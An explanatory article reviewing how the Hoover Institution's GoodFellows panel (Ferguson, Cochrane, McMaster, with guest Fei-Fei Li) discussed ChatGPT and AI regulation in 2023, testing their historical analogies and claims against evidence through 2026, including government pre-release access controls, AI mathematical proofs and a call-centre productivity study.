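# Hoover's GoodFellows on ChatGPT and generative AI in 2023

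## The 2023 episodes and the people in them

GoodFellows is a video programme and podcast of the Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre at Stanford University. Three Hoover senior fellows, the historian Niall Ferguson, the economist John Cochrane and the retired general H.R. McMaster, discuss current affairs with a moderator, Bill Whalen, and often a guest. The programme started in the spring of 2020, during the pandemic lockdowns (Hoover Institution, 2024), and later widened its subjects to war, economics and American politics. In 2023 the panel discussed artificial intelligence for about half of each of two episodes, and returned to it for one question in a third.

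The first conversation took place less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and none of the three fellows works on AI. They argued about whether governments should restrain the technology, what it would do to elections, jobs and warfare, and whether the United States could keep its lead over China. Enough has happened by December 2026 to judge much of what they said, though how much weight a remark deserves also depends on what the speaker could have known.

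### The speakers

Cochrane's field is finance and monetary economics. According to the biographies on the Hoover Institution's *GoodFellows* page, he also has a physics degree from MIT and is an adjunct scholar of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. His technical questions show that he is comfortable with statistics. His claims about economic growth and the behaviour of regulators are closest to his own work. He is well read, but he is not a specialist in what neural networks can or cannot do.

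Ferguson has written sixteen books, including *Doom: The Politics of Catastrophe* (2021) and the first volume of a biography of Henry Kissinger. He cites Kissinger's late writing on AI in both main episodes. He is a columnist for Bloomberg and founded Greenmantle, an advisory firm that sells geopolitical forecasts. He argues mostly from precedent, and his account of the technology is second-hand.

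McMaster served thirty-four years in the US Army and was President Trump's national security adviser in 2017 and 2018. Before that appointment, he was responsible for designing the army's future force. When he talks about targeting, intelligence or spare parts, he is describing work he has seen firsthand. Whalen, a former speechwriter for a governor of California, mostly asks questions, often by reading out a quotation for the others to debate.

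Fei-Fei Li, the guest in August, is the only AI researcher in any of these episodes. She is a professor of computer science at Stanford and co-director of its Institute for Human-Centered AI, and she ran the university's AI laboratory from 2013 to 2018. During a sabbatical in those years, she was chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud. Her research includes computer vision, robotics and health care, and most of her examples come from hospitals and the care of old people.

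### The episodes

The subject had come up before 2023. In November 2022 the guest was Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, and the Hoover Institution summary of that episode opens by imagining a world in which AI completes people's work and thoughts. McMaster was absent. The Hoover Institution's *GoodFellows* podcast feed dates the release to 10 November, about three weeks before ChatGPT came out. The year-end episode, released on 14 December, took in ChatGPT's "upending of essay writing", in the words of the Hoover Institution summary, along with Ukraine, inflation and Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. The three episodes of 2023 in which the panel talked about AI are these:

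| Episode | Recorded | Part on AI | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rage Against the Machine: The Good Fellows Discuss AI" | 19 April 2023 | About the first half | The leak of Pentagon documents on a gaming chat group; marijuana laws |
| "AI and A-Bombs: Is Everything A-Okay?" | 8 August 2023 | About the first half, with Li | Truman's decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki; nuclear proliferation; US politics |
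| "Known Unknowns, the Rolling Stones, and Karl Rove" | 27 November 2023 | One question in the closing "lightning round" of quick answers, and a joke | The 2024 presidential race; the war in Gaza; elections in Europe and Argentina |

Each of the two long discussions opens with a clip that sets an alarmed tone. In the April clip, two unnamed speakers agree that regulation usually arrives only after a disaster, which might be too late with AI (Hoover Institution, 2023). In the August clip, Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, recalls the line about becoming death (Hoover Institution, 2023).

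The panel also discussed AI outside the segments set aside for it. In April, during a discussion of the Pentagon leak, Cochrane hoped that an AI might learn both to keep secrets and to connect scattered intelligence. McMaster advised companies to use AI to spot unusual behaviour on their networks. Whalen then asked for the best depiction of AI in popular entertainment. Cochrane chose HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and pointed out that the human in the film "quietly unplugged him". Ferguson chose *Demon Seed*, a 1977 film in which a computer takes over its creator's house and impregnates his wife. McMaster picked the opening track of a 1969 Moody Blues album, a dialogue between a man and a machine-like voice of the establishment. Cochrane's and Ferguson's picks match their arguments rather well.

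The end of the August episode has one substantive question, on American limits on selling advanced chips to China, and two asides about the proposed cage fight between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. McMaster joked that the fight proved AI had already taken over. Ferguson, who had warned in April that the technology was growing too powerful too fast, spoke of looking back on the fight once "the AI bubble deflates". The two views are compatible, since a technology can be both dangerous and overpriced. In November, according to the Hoover Institution (2023) transcript, Whalen asked about Sam Altman's return as chief executive of OpenAI after a brief dismissal, and Cochrane later remarked that the Beatles had perfected "coming back from the dead via AI".

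AI does not appear in the summaries of the other episodes in the Hoover Institution's *GoodFellows* feed (January to April) or its *GoodFellows* listing (May to October). The panel answered viewers' questions in September without mentioning it, even during a long exchange about drones in Ukraine. One answer in that Hoover Institution transcript is still relevant to the subject. Asked whether people who foresee one crisis are good at foreseeing the next, Ferguson replied that prophets of doom are wrong at least nine times out of ten and that their readers forget to keep score. He said his own firm does keep score and gets perhaps two-thirds of its predictions right. The Hoover Institution (2023) recorded the last episode of the year on 11 December with the journalist Bari Weiss. It dealt with antisemitism at universities and Kissinger's death. Nobody raised AI, and there was no lightning round.

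The transcripts are rough and should be quoted with care. They often spell Ferguson's first name "Neil", they turn Yudkowsky into "Jodkowski", and the November transcript credits several remarks to Donald Rumsfeld, who died in 2021 and appears only in the opening clip. Where a speaker label doesn't fit a remark, the content of the remark is a better guide to who was speaking.

### What the public had seen by April 2023

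The April argument was mainly about one kind of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or video on request. A large language model is a program that estimates, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next word is. (Strictly, it works with "tokens", which are words or pieces of words.) Its makers run it over an enormous quantity of writing. At each point the program assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word, and the training procedure compares that estimate with the word that actually follows. It then nudges the program's internal numbers, the parameters, so that the actual word would have scored a little higher. In symbols, training reduces the average of

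−log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the word that came next and w₁ to wₜ₋₁ are the words before it. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right word a probability of one half incurs a penalty of about 0.7. If it gave that word one chance in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6.

The program writes by picking a word according to its own estimates, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Further training on example answers and on people's ratings of answers makes it behave like a conversation partner. The basic procedure favors likely text, which is often true, but it does not check facts. In August, Cochrane gave Li a fair summary when he said the models grew out of predicting the next word from the previous 30,000. Li accepted the description and stressed the models' scale, with training data the size of the internet and billions or trillions of parameters. She said even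 philosophers would disagree about whether a machine built this way deserves to be called intelligent.

ChatGPT let anyone with a web browser use such a model. Kahn (2022), in *Is ChatGPT the end of trust?*, found it "shockingly good" at imitating almost any form of human writing, from computer code to poetry, but its answers mixed accurate statements with many errors. Li thought this direct experience explained the sudden public interest better than any earlier AI feat did. People had watched on television as a computer mastered the board game Go, but most people do not play Go, whereas everyone holds conversations.

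In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly stronger model. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said the pause should be "public and verifiable". It cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and argued that this point had come. Fortune (2023) reported that the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one, but that it did not explain how anyone would verify compliance. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among more than 1,100 early signatories, and the number later passed 20,000.

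Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, went much further in an article that TIME published on 29 March. He expected that a sufficiently powerful AI, built under the conditions of the time, would kill everyone on Earth. Engineers normally learn from failures, but he argued that nobody would survive this one, so the first critical attempt would have to succeed. He saw no sign of the necessary care. He thought progress in capabilities was far ahead of progress in alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims match what people intend. He argued that the whole field would have to shut down if it were held to the standards engineers apply to an ordinary bridge.

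Ferguson cited Yudkowsky in April without endorsing him. He said he had tried ChatGPT but not yet GPT-4, which he described as still more astonishing. For evidence about GPT-4 he relied on people who had used it, especially Reid Hoffman, a friend and OpenAI backer whose book *Impromptu* names the model as co-author. Cowen interviewed Hoffman about the book that May in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (2023). The example that most struck Ferguson was a light-bulb joke in the style of the comedian Jerry Seinfeld. Because Hoffman had invested in OpenAI and selected the examples himself, the book is weak evidence of how GPT-4 usually performs. It is better evidence of what the model could do at its best, which is arguably what matters for Ferguson's worry about imitation.

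### Opening positions

In April, Ferguson began by saying, "I'm with Elon Musk on this," and called the technology far more dangerous than people generally realised. He exempted some of it, praising AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. He feared language models' ability to mimic people, which he expected to do "diabolical" things to politics and public debate. He wanted international limits on AI while the United States was still ahead.

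Cochrane replied that everybody had lost their minds. He was "a huge booster" who saw a useful, often inaccurate tool that might at last speed up economic growth. The threat he took seriously was regulation imposed before anyone had observed harm, because he expected officials who tried to control misinformation to end up censoring. His one large exception was war, where he thought countries could agree not to let AI fire weapons.

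McMaster, whom Whalen calls the resident optimist, said he sided more with Ferguson this time. He accepted Cochrane's list of benefits and added some from military intelligence and logistics, but he recalled how few people had foreseen the harm the internet would do to privacy and trust. He thought the danger came from people using AI, especially people racing one another, and he preferred agreed ethical standards to regulation.

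Whalen presented Li with two extreme views of AI, one from the head of Google, who had called it more profound than fire or electricity, and the other from Yudkowsky. Li agreed that AI was profound and did not directly address extinction. She worried about human dignity, jobs, democracy and the global order, but also insisted on conveying hope, particularly for education, medicine and scientific discovery. She wanted to bring AI under the rules that already govern fields such as health care, finance and transport.

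The speakers disagreed partly because they had different technologies in mind. Cochrane judged language models as they stood, and kept adding "for the moment". Ferguson judged them by how fast they were improving and thought there was no time to wait. McMaster was talking about a range of military technologies that includes image recognition and data analysis, and Li about a technology that would affect every industry. So when Cochrane attacked regulation in August, he was mostly thinking of officials deciding what a chatbot may say. Li, who defended it a few minutes later, was thinking of a program that analyzes a chest X-ray and reports a lung nodule to the patient.

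## Arguments from history about whether to regulate AI

Cochrane was the only one of the four speakers to make a full case against pre-emptive regulation, meaning rules imposed before anyone has seen a technology do harm. He made it in parts, between interruptions, over the two conversations.

### Cochrane's case

In the April Hoover Institution transcript, one speaker begins his argument from history by saying that no pundit has ever accurately forecast what a major new technology would do. He cites the printing press, the steam engine and the computer, and later adds the machine gun. By that reasoning, anyone writing rules for language models in 2023 would also be guessing. Reason (2023) made a similar complaint about the pause letter, which called for powerful systems to be developed only once people were confident that the effects would be good. Reason objected that this would take nearly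 perfect foresight.

Cochrane then asked who would write the rules. People kept saying that "we" should pause AI, and he replied that "we" could only mean existing agencies. He named the ones responsible for drugs, disease control and monetary policy, and doubted that they could pause AI "in just the right way". He also imagined the officials responsible for environmental reviews taking 10 to 15 years to certify each of McMaster's military inventions.

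Cochrane feared censorship because an agency that controls a language model controls what people can read. In the August Hoover Institution transcript, he cited the letter in which 51 former intelligence officials cast doubt on the Hunter Biden laptop story before the 2020 election. He said that the signatories knew their claim was false and that censorship of the news reports followed. He overstated this. The letter said the story looked like a Russian operation but admitted that the signatories had no evidence of Russian involvement, and Twitter had blocked links to the story several days before the letter appeared. The episode supports the narrower point that people with official credentials can misjudge what is disinformation during an election.

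He also argued that China would carry on regardless of what America did. Inviting Ferguson to correct him, he recalled a Chinese emperor who gave up ocean-going ships and left the seas to the Portuguese.

Finally, he thought it was far too early to regulate AI. He compared AI in 2023 to quantum mechanics in 1923, and argued that nobody should have stopped the physics because it might someday lead to bombs. His case depends mostly on this claim that it is early. Clumsy agencies and poor foresight are good reasons to wait if there is plenty of time, but if there isn't, they remain problems without making it safe to wait.

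The dates are less reassuring than Cochrane made them sound. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, which gave a specific warning of the atomic bomb, and the first bomb exploded less than seven years later, in July 1945. Nobody on the panel mentioned that there was an attempt at a voluntary pause during that period. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing work on chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and physicists in America and Britain didn't agree to stop until 1940.

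### Three replies

Ferguson broke in almost at once to say that George Orwell had foreseen the consequences of the atomic bomb. He was right about that. In "You and the Atom Bomb", an essay of October 1945, Orwell reasoned that such an expensive weapon would belong to two or three enormous states, which would tacitly agree not to use it on each other and would live in a permanent "cold war". (He also thought these states might prove as stable as the slave empires of antiquity, and one of them collapsed in 1991.)

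A single good forecast disproves the claim that nobody ever makes them, but it wouldn't have helped a government in 1945 decide which of many forecasters to believe. The same problem arose with the machine gun. In 1898 the Polish financier Jan Bloch argued that modern firepower would lead to long wars of entrenchment, and most generals ignored him. Ferguson's remark that September that prophets of doom are wrong nine times out of ten is hard to square with much confidence in foresight. Cochrane would have had a stronger argument if he had said that people can't pick out the right forecast in time.

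Ferguson's larger argument was about treaties. He said that if someone like Cochrane had been in charge between 1945 and 1969, no conventions would have limited nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and many more countries would now have the bomb. He thought timing was crucial, and that the United States should set standards for AI while it was ahead of China, as he said it had done for atomic weapons while it was ahead of the Soviet Union. He cited experiments on human genetics in China as proof that outsiders can restrain the country.

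McMaster looked for a position both his colleagues could accept. He preferred ethical standards to regulation, but doubted that China would adopt American ones. He would instead take each use of AI separately, identify who was competing in it, and look for laws or guidelines they could all agree to. This is more practical than a general pause, but it lets the most reluctant competitor decide how strict the rules are.

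Li defended her plan to rely on existing regulators by comparing AI with doctors. Doctors have to pass examinations before they diagnose anyone, she said, so a program that reads X-rays should be at least as good as a professional. Cochrane called this a "very benevolent view of how regulation works in our political system". Li granted that the existing regulatory frameworks were imperfect but considered them a layer of protection.

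Her example was already common practice. By then the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 500 medical devices that use AI, most of them in radiology, which suggests that requiring approval before sale doesn't necessarily stop progress. But an AI that reads scans has one task, and a regulator can compare its answers with known diagnoses. Cochrane was worried about chatbots, which can't be tested this way because they will discuss anything.

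By August nobody on the panel was defending the pause. Li asked whether humanity had ever halted a technology on the scale of fire or electricity. Ferguson cited the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing, but conceded that printing had continued elsewhere and that a worldwide ban was not an option. The panel broadly accepted international agreements on the most dangerous uses, such as letting AI fire weapons. Cochrane wanted such agreements once the danger had become clearer, while Ferguson wanted them immediately.

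### How the precedents hold up

Cochrane said in April that the Catholic Church might have worried about printing "if they had had the chance to regulate it". The Church did regulate printing. Pope Innocent VIII told printers in 1487 to submit books for approval, and Leo X made the rule general in 1515, two years before Luther's theses. Protestants censored as well. First Things' *The Typographical Reformation* describes how Sebastian Castellio's reading of the Song of Songs displeased the ministers of Geneva. Castellio fled to Basel, became professor of Greek and went on publishing, including works against Calvin. Cochrane later corrected himself in a 2024 essay, acknowledging widespread church censorship in a passage quoted in the blog post *Fabulous essay on the history of trying to regulate technology* (2024).

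The correction supports his argument about censorship, since licensing targeted doctrine and writers escaped it by moving to the next jurisdiction. But it weakens his argument about foresight, because the popes correctly feared that print would spread heresy but missed nearly everything else it led to, such as the scientific journal. Some of those developments took a very long time to appear, and a regulator in 1460 would have seen print as a faster way to copy manuscripts. In a World Economic Forum podcast, the journalist Jeff Jarvis points out that early printers mostly imitated scribes, and that page numbers and title pages arrived only around 1500.

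Ferguson's Ottoman example is shakier. In a 2017 article titled "Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?", the historian Kathryn Schwartz found very thin evidence for the decrees of 1485 and 1515 by which sultans are usually said to have banned printing, and she traced the story largely to European writers. Jewish printers were working in Constantinople by the 1490s. Ottoman Muslims had no press of their own for Turkish books until the 1720s, but weak demand and the strength of the manuscript trade may explain much of the delay. The error does little harm to Ferguson's argument, because he had already conceded the point the example was meant to prove.

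The Ming voyages matter more to Cochrane, who returned to them in 2024 and 2026. Admiral Zheng He led seven state expeditions between 1405 and 1433, some as far as East Africa. Cochrane's essay dates a ban on ocean voyages to 1430, but that is the year the emperor ordered the last expedition. The court then let the programme lapse because the fleets were expensive, defending the Mongol frontier also took money, and civil officials resented the eunuchs who ran the expeditions. The separate ban on private sea trade dates from 1371. Popular accounts such as HumanProgress confuse this ban with the end of the state expeditions.

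This seriously weakens the analogy. Ending the voyages looks more like cancelling a government space programme than regulating an invention out of fear. The ban on private trade fits Cochrane's argument better, because it did suppress commerce for the sake of control. Neither supports his remark in the 2026 interview that he and his host speak English because the ships were burned.

The treaties in Ferguson's history are real, but the timing is wrong. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. In June 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous atomic work everywhere and America would eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union would not accept inspection and penalties before American disarmament, and the plan failed. Countries first signed the non-proliferation treaty in 1968, when five nations had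 already tested nuclear weapons. Both superpowers wanted the treaty because each wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else.

So the lead Ferguson wanted to use had not produced an agreement the first time. His broader claim is somewhat better supported. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within about a decade, and in 2026 there are nine. The treaty helped limit the number, as did American security guarantees to countries that might otherwise have built a bomb. Legal scholars have begun to discuss this history in relation to AI. The review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) covers recent books on AI alongside Waqar Zaidi's study of aviation, atomic energy and internationalism between 1920 and 1950.

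In August Ferguson went further and said that Cold War governments had successfully banned countries from developing chemical and biological weapons, and certainly from using them. That is wrong. The 1972 convention banned biological weapons but had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Moscow admitted violating the convention only in 1992. The convention that bans the possession of chemical weapons opened for signature in 1993, after the Cold War. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s.

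These mistakes weaken the claim that a convention restrains a rival simply by existing, but they don't show that treaties are useless. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in July 2023, a month before Ferguson spoke. Verification seems to have mattered more than who was ahead, and the pause letter had not explained how verification would work.

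The remaining example is the gene-edited babies. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned the work, a Shenzhen court sent He to prison in 2019, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Ferguson cited the case as evidence that "we" had constrained China, but no international treaty bound it. China punished He under its own law, though foreign outrage probably helped. The case is evidence against Cochrane's certainty that China won't stop, at least when a technology brings embarrassment and no military advantage. But China punished He after the births, which fits Cochrane's preference for acting after a problem appears.

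### Altman's return and the secret of the bomb

The atomic comparison came up again in November, when Whalen likened Sam Altman's return to OpenAI to Napoleon's return from exile. In the Hoover Institution transcript, Cochrane blames the episode on the confusion of nonprofit and commercial boards and the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many followers in AI safety. He is pleased that the technology will probably end up with people who know how to use it.

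OpenAI's board had complained of a lack of candour, but Ferguson suspected a dispute over how fast Altman wanted to go. He thought Microsoft was the main winner. He wondered whether AI was like the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, but governed like nineteenth-century railroads. This made him uneasy, but he admitted, "I can't really define what we can do better at this point." In April he had wanted international standards quickly. Seven months later he thought too much of the technology was already out to be contained, and that how OpenAI was run probably didn't matter much.

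Cochrane answered that software can be copied, that hundreds of language models existed, and that AI had "no big single secret" like the one behind the bomb. This is a good objection to supervising one company and hoping that the rest follow. But secrecy was never the main barrier to building a bomb either. The American government published a general account of the physics in August 1945, but making enough enriched uranium or plutonium remained hard, which is why nuclear inspectors count material. Li had made the corresponding point about AI in August, that algorithms spread instantly but running them takes chips. Chips would therefore be the natural place to start for anyone trying to control AI.

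### "Just relax"

Cochrane made the argument at greatest length in "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax", his contribution to a Stanford collection modelled on the Federalist Papers. Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers* (2024) quotes his thesis that "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy". He adds that regulation fails because planners lack the information that prices carry, their rules have unintended effects, and established firms use the rules to keep out competitors. He accuses the large AI companies of already doing this by using fears about safety against start-ups and freely shared models.

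Cochrane's best new example is aviation. In a passage that Sooran quotes in *Cochrane's Law*, he asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rule book for the Boeing 737 without killing air travel. Surely it could not have. The United States began to license pilots and certify aircraft only in 1926, more than two decades after the Wright brothers first flew. Today, no airline may carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has approved the design. The example supports waiting to regulate a new technology at first and requiring approval before use later, but it doesn't settle how far along AI is.

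Other examples are weaker. Cochrane writes that rice enriched with vitamin A has saved the eyesight of millions, but farmers have barely grown it. He also cites *Murthy v. Missouri* as revealing government censorship of social media, although the Supreme Court dismissed that case in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone.

In the conclusion, Cochrane responds to the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued that disruption has unforeseen consequences and that society should therefore pay closer attention to it. Cochrane argues that regulators can't do anything about consequences that are unforeseeable. He prefers competition, the rule of law and fixing problems as they occur, and ends, "Relax. It's going to be great." The law professor Eugene Volokh, who reprinted the passage in Reason's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, was "somewhat more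 worried".

The reversal works only if mistakes remain fixable. Cochrane says there has always been time to learn and correct, which is true of looms and cars. Yudkowsky denies that this would be true of a sufficiently powerful AI, and the fact that people survived earlier technologies can't settle the disagreement. A commenter in the forum thread *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* agreed with Cochrane that governments would regulate AI badly, and for that reason favoured an international pause, which would demand less technical competence. A pause would still require a lot of diplomatic skill, as the Baruch Plan did.

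Cochrane held to his position in a 2026 interview with the Cato Institute. Hundreds of economists and AI researchers had signed a statement calling for guardrails to steer AI, and some of them wanted regulators to approve the most advanced models before release, much as they approve drugs. Cochrane asked what market failure such approval would correct. He predicted that the examiner would begin by asking the model about the winner of the 2020 election or about Tiananmen Square. He granted that dangers such as cyberattacks ranked above job losses, and that "unknown unknowns" ranked higher still.

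### Testing before release in 2026

By then the US government was already deciding who could use some models. An executive order in June 2026 created a framework for developers to give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had set the limit at 90 days, according to the blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. The order described the arrangement as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have imposed one without authority from Congress.

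Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary". The government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, a step the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the administration revoked public access to the model because of security fears. Later in June, OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that this should not become "the long-term default".

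In July, CNBC reported that the administration was now choosing which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration did not approve releases, according to ChinaTechNews' repost of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress called it voluntary "in name only". Conner's October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026), also described the result as de facto licensing and noted that the public still did not know which models it covered.

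A fair amount of this supports Cochrane's view. Officials gained power over a new technology, with few visible limits, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that they had used it to punish Anthropic, which had been feuding with the administration over military uses of its models. But the administration had come to office opposed to AI regulation and had rescinded earlier requirements, and it improvised when a model frightened it. Holding off on legislation did not keep the government from intervening, and companies ended up with rules that they could neither read in advance nor easily challenge. The fear was also about hacking, a more specific danger than the vague unease that Cochrane had mocked. This happened only three years after he had likened AI's situation to 1923.

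His prediction about censorship has less support so far. The interventions reported in the summer of 2026 restricted who could use a model, and none of the reports describes officials dictating what a model may say. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that restrictions on access could lead to control over speech, because a government that can block a company's revenue can attach conditions. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing of them either way. These protections would be a partial safeguard, but courts would find them hard to enforce against a framework that the government won't publish.

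## Claims that experiments and measurements can check: ability, work and biology

Whether a government should hold back a model depends partly on what the model can do, and some of the speakers' 2023 claims about that were specific enough to test. Cochrane thought language models only imitated people and would be a boon to low-skilled workers. McMaster feared they would spread the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. There is now decent evidence on all three points.

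### Imitation and discovery

In April, according to the Hoover Institution transcript, Cochrane called a language model "for the moment, a mimic". Ferguson agreed that it was a mimic, and this was why he worried about politics. He disliked the name "artificial intelligence" and preferred "non-human or inhuman intelligence" because he thought the machine works differently from a mind and only imitates one.

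His best example was the Seinfeld joke in Reid Hoffman's book, about how many restaurant inspectors it takes to change a light bulb. Ferguson thought GPT-4 had caught the style "with extraordinary precision". A hand-picked joke can't show whether an audience that didn't know who wrote it would prefer it to a human impressionist's work. It also tests imitation, the skill that next-word training rewards most directly. The internet is full of Seinfeld dialogue and light-bulb jokes, though nobody may have combined them with restaurant inspectors before. The joke is therefore weak evidence about whether the models can do anything but imitate.

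In August, Cochrane asked Li whether language models could do better than their training data. He described image recognition as a "big nonlinear regression" in which people label 100,000 pictures as ducks, dogs or chimps, and a program fits a formula that predicts the labels from the pixels. Language models seemed to him to do much the same with words, which made them very good at predicting what a person would say. But he had also heard that logic was somehow emerging from this process.

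In the Hoover Institution transcript, Li says that whether a model can match a human depends on which ability is meant. A model can match Einstein when he is buying an apple and asking the price, she says, but not when he is producing the equation of special relativity. She explains that the data include plenty of examples of people talking about apples, but not enough of anything that would teach a model to come up with relativity.

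That was a sensible description of the models of August 2023. Since about 2024, however, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. A model can learn a method this way even if no human ever wrote it down, so the shortage Li pointed to matters less in any field where somebody can check the answer.

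Mathematics is such a field, and a proof of an open problem can't have been in the training data. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. Points one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a carefully chosen grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that for any fixed ε > 0, no arrangement of sufficiently many points could have more than n^(1+ε) such pairs. The model showed that the exponent can exceed 1 by some fixed amount for arbitrarily large n. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model found the proof in response to a straightforward query to a chatbot, and experts called its method "clever" and "elegant".

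On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. A wave that comes to a focus can form a very sharp peak, but Sogge conjectured that such peaks can't last, so a typical moment is much milder than the worst one. The precise version uses a number p that sets how heavily peaks count. In d dimensions, a wave at a single moment can be rougher than its starting state by (d − 1)(1/2 − 1/p) derivatives, and the conjecture is that averaging over time recovers almost 1/p of a derivative when p is at least 2d/(d − 1). Mathematicians had already proved this in two dimensions, and the new proof covers every dimension. It also settles two other famous problems that follow from the conjecture, including the Kakeya conjecture about sets that contain a line segment in every direction. Yang (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, a report for the Chinese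 site DoNews, identifies the key step as a newly constructed auxiliary equation. By 19 October OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

Unlike the Seinfeld joke, some of this work has a measured failure rate. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the problems attempted. That rate is low, but mathematicians had not managed to solve these problems, and each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, and most of the rest were general proofs, which are harder to explain as a lucky search.

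Cochrane said "for the moment" and Li said "today's AI", so neither was wrong about 2023, but "mimic" no longer fits the models of 2026. Li's comparison with Einstein is harder to settle. People had already posed all these mathematical problems, whereas Einstein's achievement in 1905 wasn't mainly solving a set problem. Hendrik Lorentz had already published the central equations, and Einstein saw what they implied about time.

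The closest comparison is a physics result that OpenAI obtained with GPT-5.2 earlier in the year, which is far harder than buying an apple but isn't a new theory of space and time. In a comment OpenAI published with the result, the physicist Nathaniel Craig called it "clearly journal-level research". The physics blog 4gravitons' *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like* (2026) was more reserved, comparing the AI's part to that of a student, who often works on a question that a senior researcher has suggested. Both descriptions can be right, since students do publish in journals.

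### Call centres

Li supported her answer about ability with a study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. By her account, contact-centre workers used ChatGPT and the quality of their work rose by 14% on average. Most of the improvement came from novices, and the best workers didn't improve at all. Cochrane replied that this was still "giving human capabilities to other humans". He later predicted that "people with low skills" would do great, as people with bad handwriting did once typewriters arrived. He thought people like the panel, who give speeches for a living, had more to worry about.

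The 14% comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li (an economist at MIT) and Lindsey Raymond. Fei-Fei Li got the general pattern right but two details wrong. First, the workers used a tool that ran on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model than ChatGPT, which a software company had trained further on the firm's own customer chats. Most of them received it in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT existed. Second, the 14% refers to customer problems resolved per hour, which is mainly a measure of speed. The average effect on customer satisfaction was close to zero.

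The firm sold business software, and its support staff, mostly in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American companies by text chat. The tool read each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. Because the firm could train only a few people at a time, colleagues on the same team got access in different months. This let the economists compare workers who had the tool with workers who didn't have it yet, using the equation

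yᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + βAIᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ.

yᵢₜ is the number of problems that worker i resolved per hour in month t. δₜ removes anything that affected everyone that month, such as tax season, and αᵢ removes lasting differences between workers. Xᵢₜ accounts for how long the worker had been in the job, and εᵢₜ is what remains unexplained. AIᵢₜ is 1 if the worker had the tool that month and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of having it.

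Without αᵢ and the control for time in the job, the tool appears to add 24%, partly because the workers who received it were already faster. With both controls, the gain is 0.30 problems per hour on a base of 1.97, or 15%, which is the figure Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* from data on 5,172 workers. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained 30% (the 2023 version had 34% for novices). With the tool, workers two months into the job did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no tool. The best workers got slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

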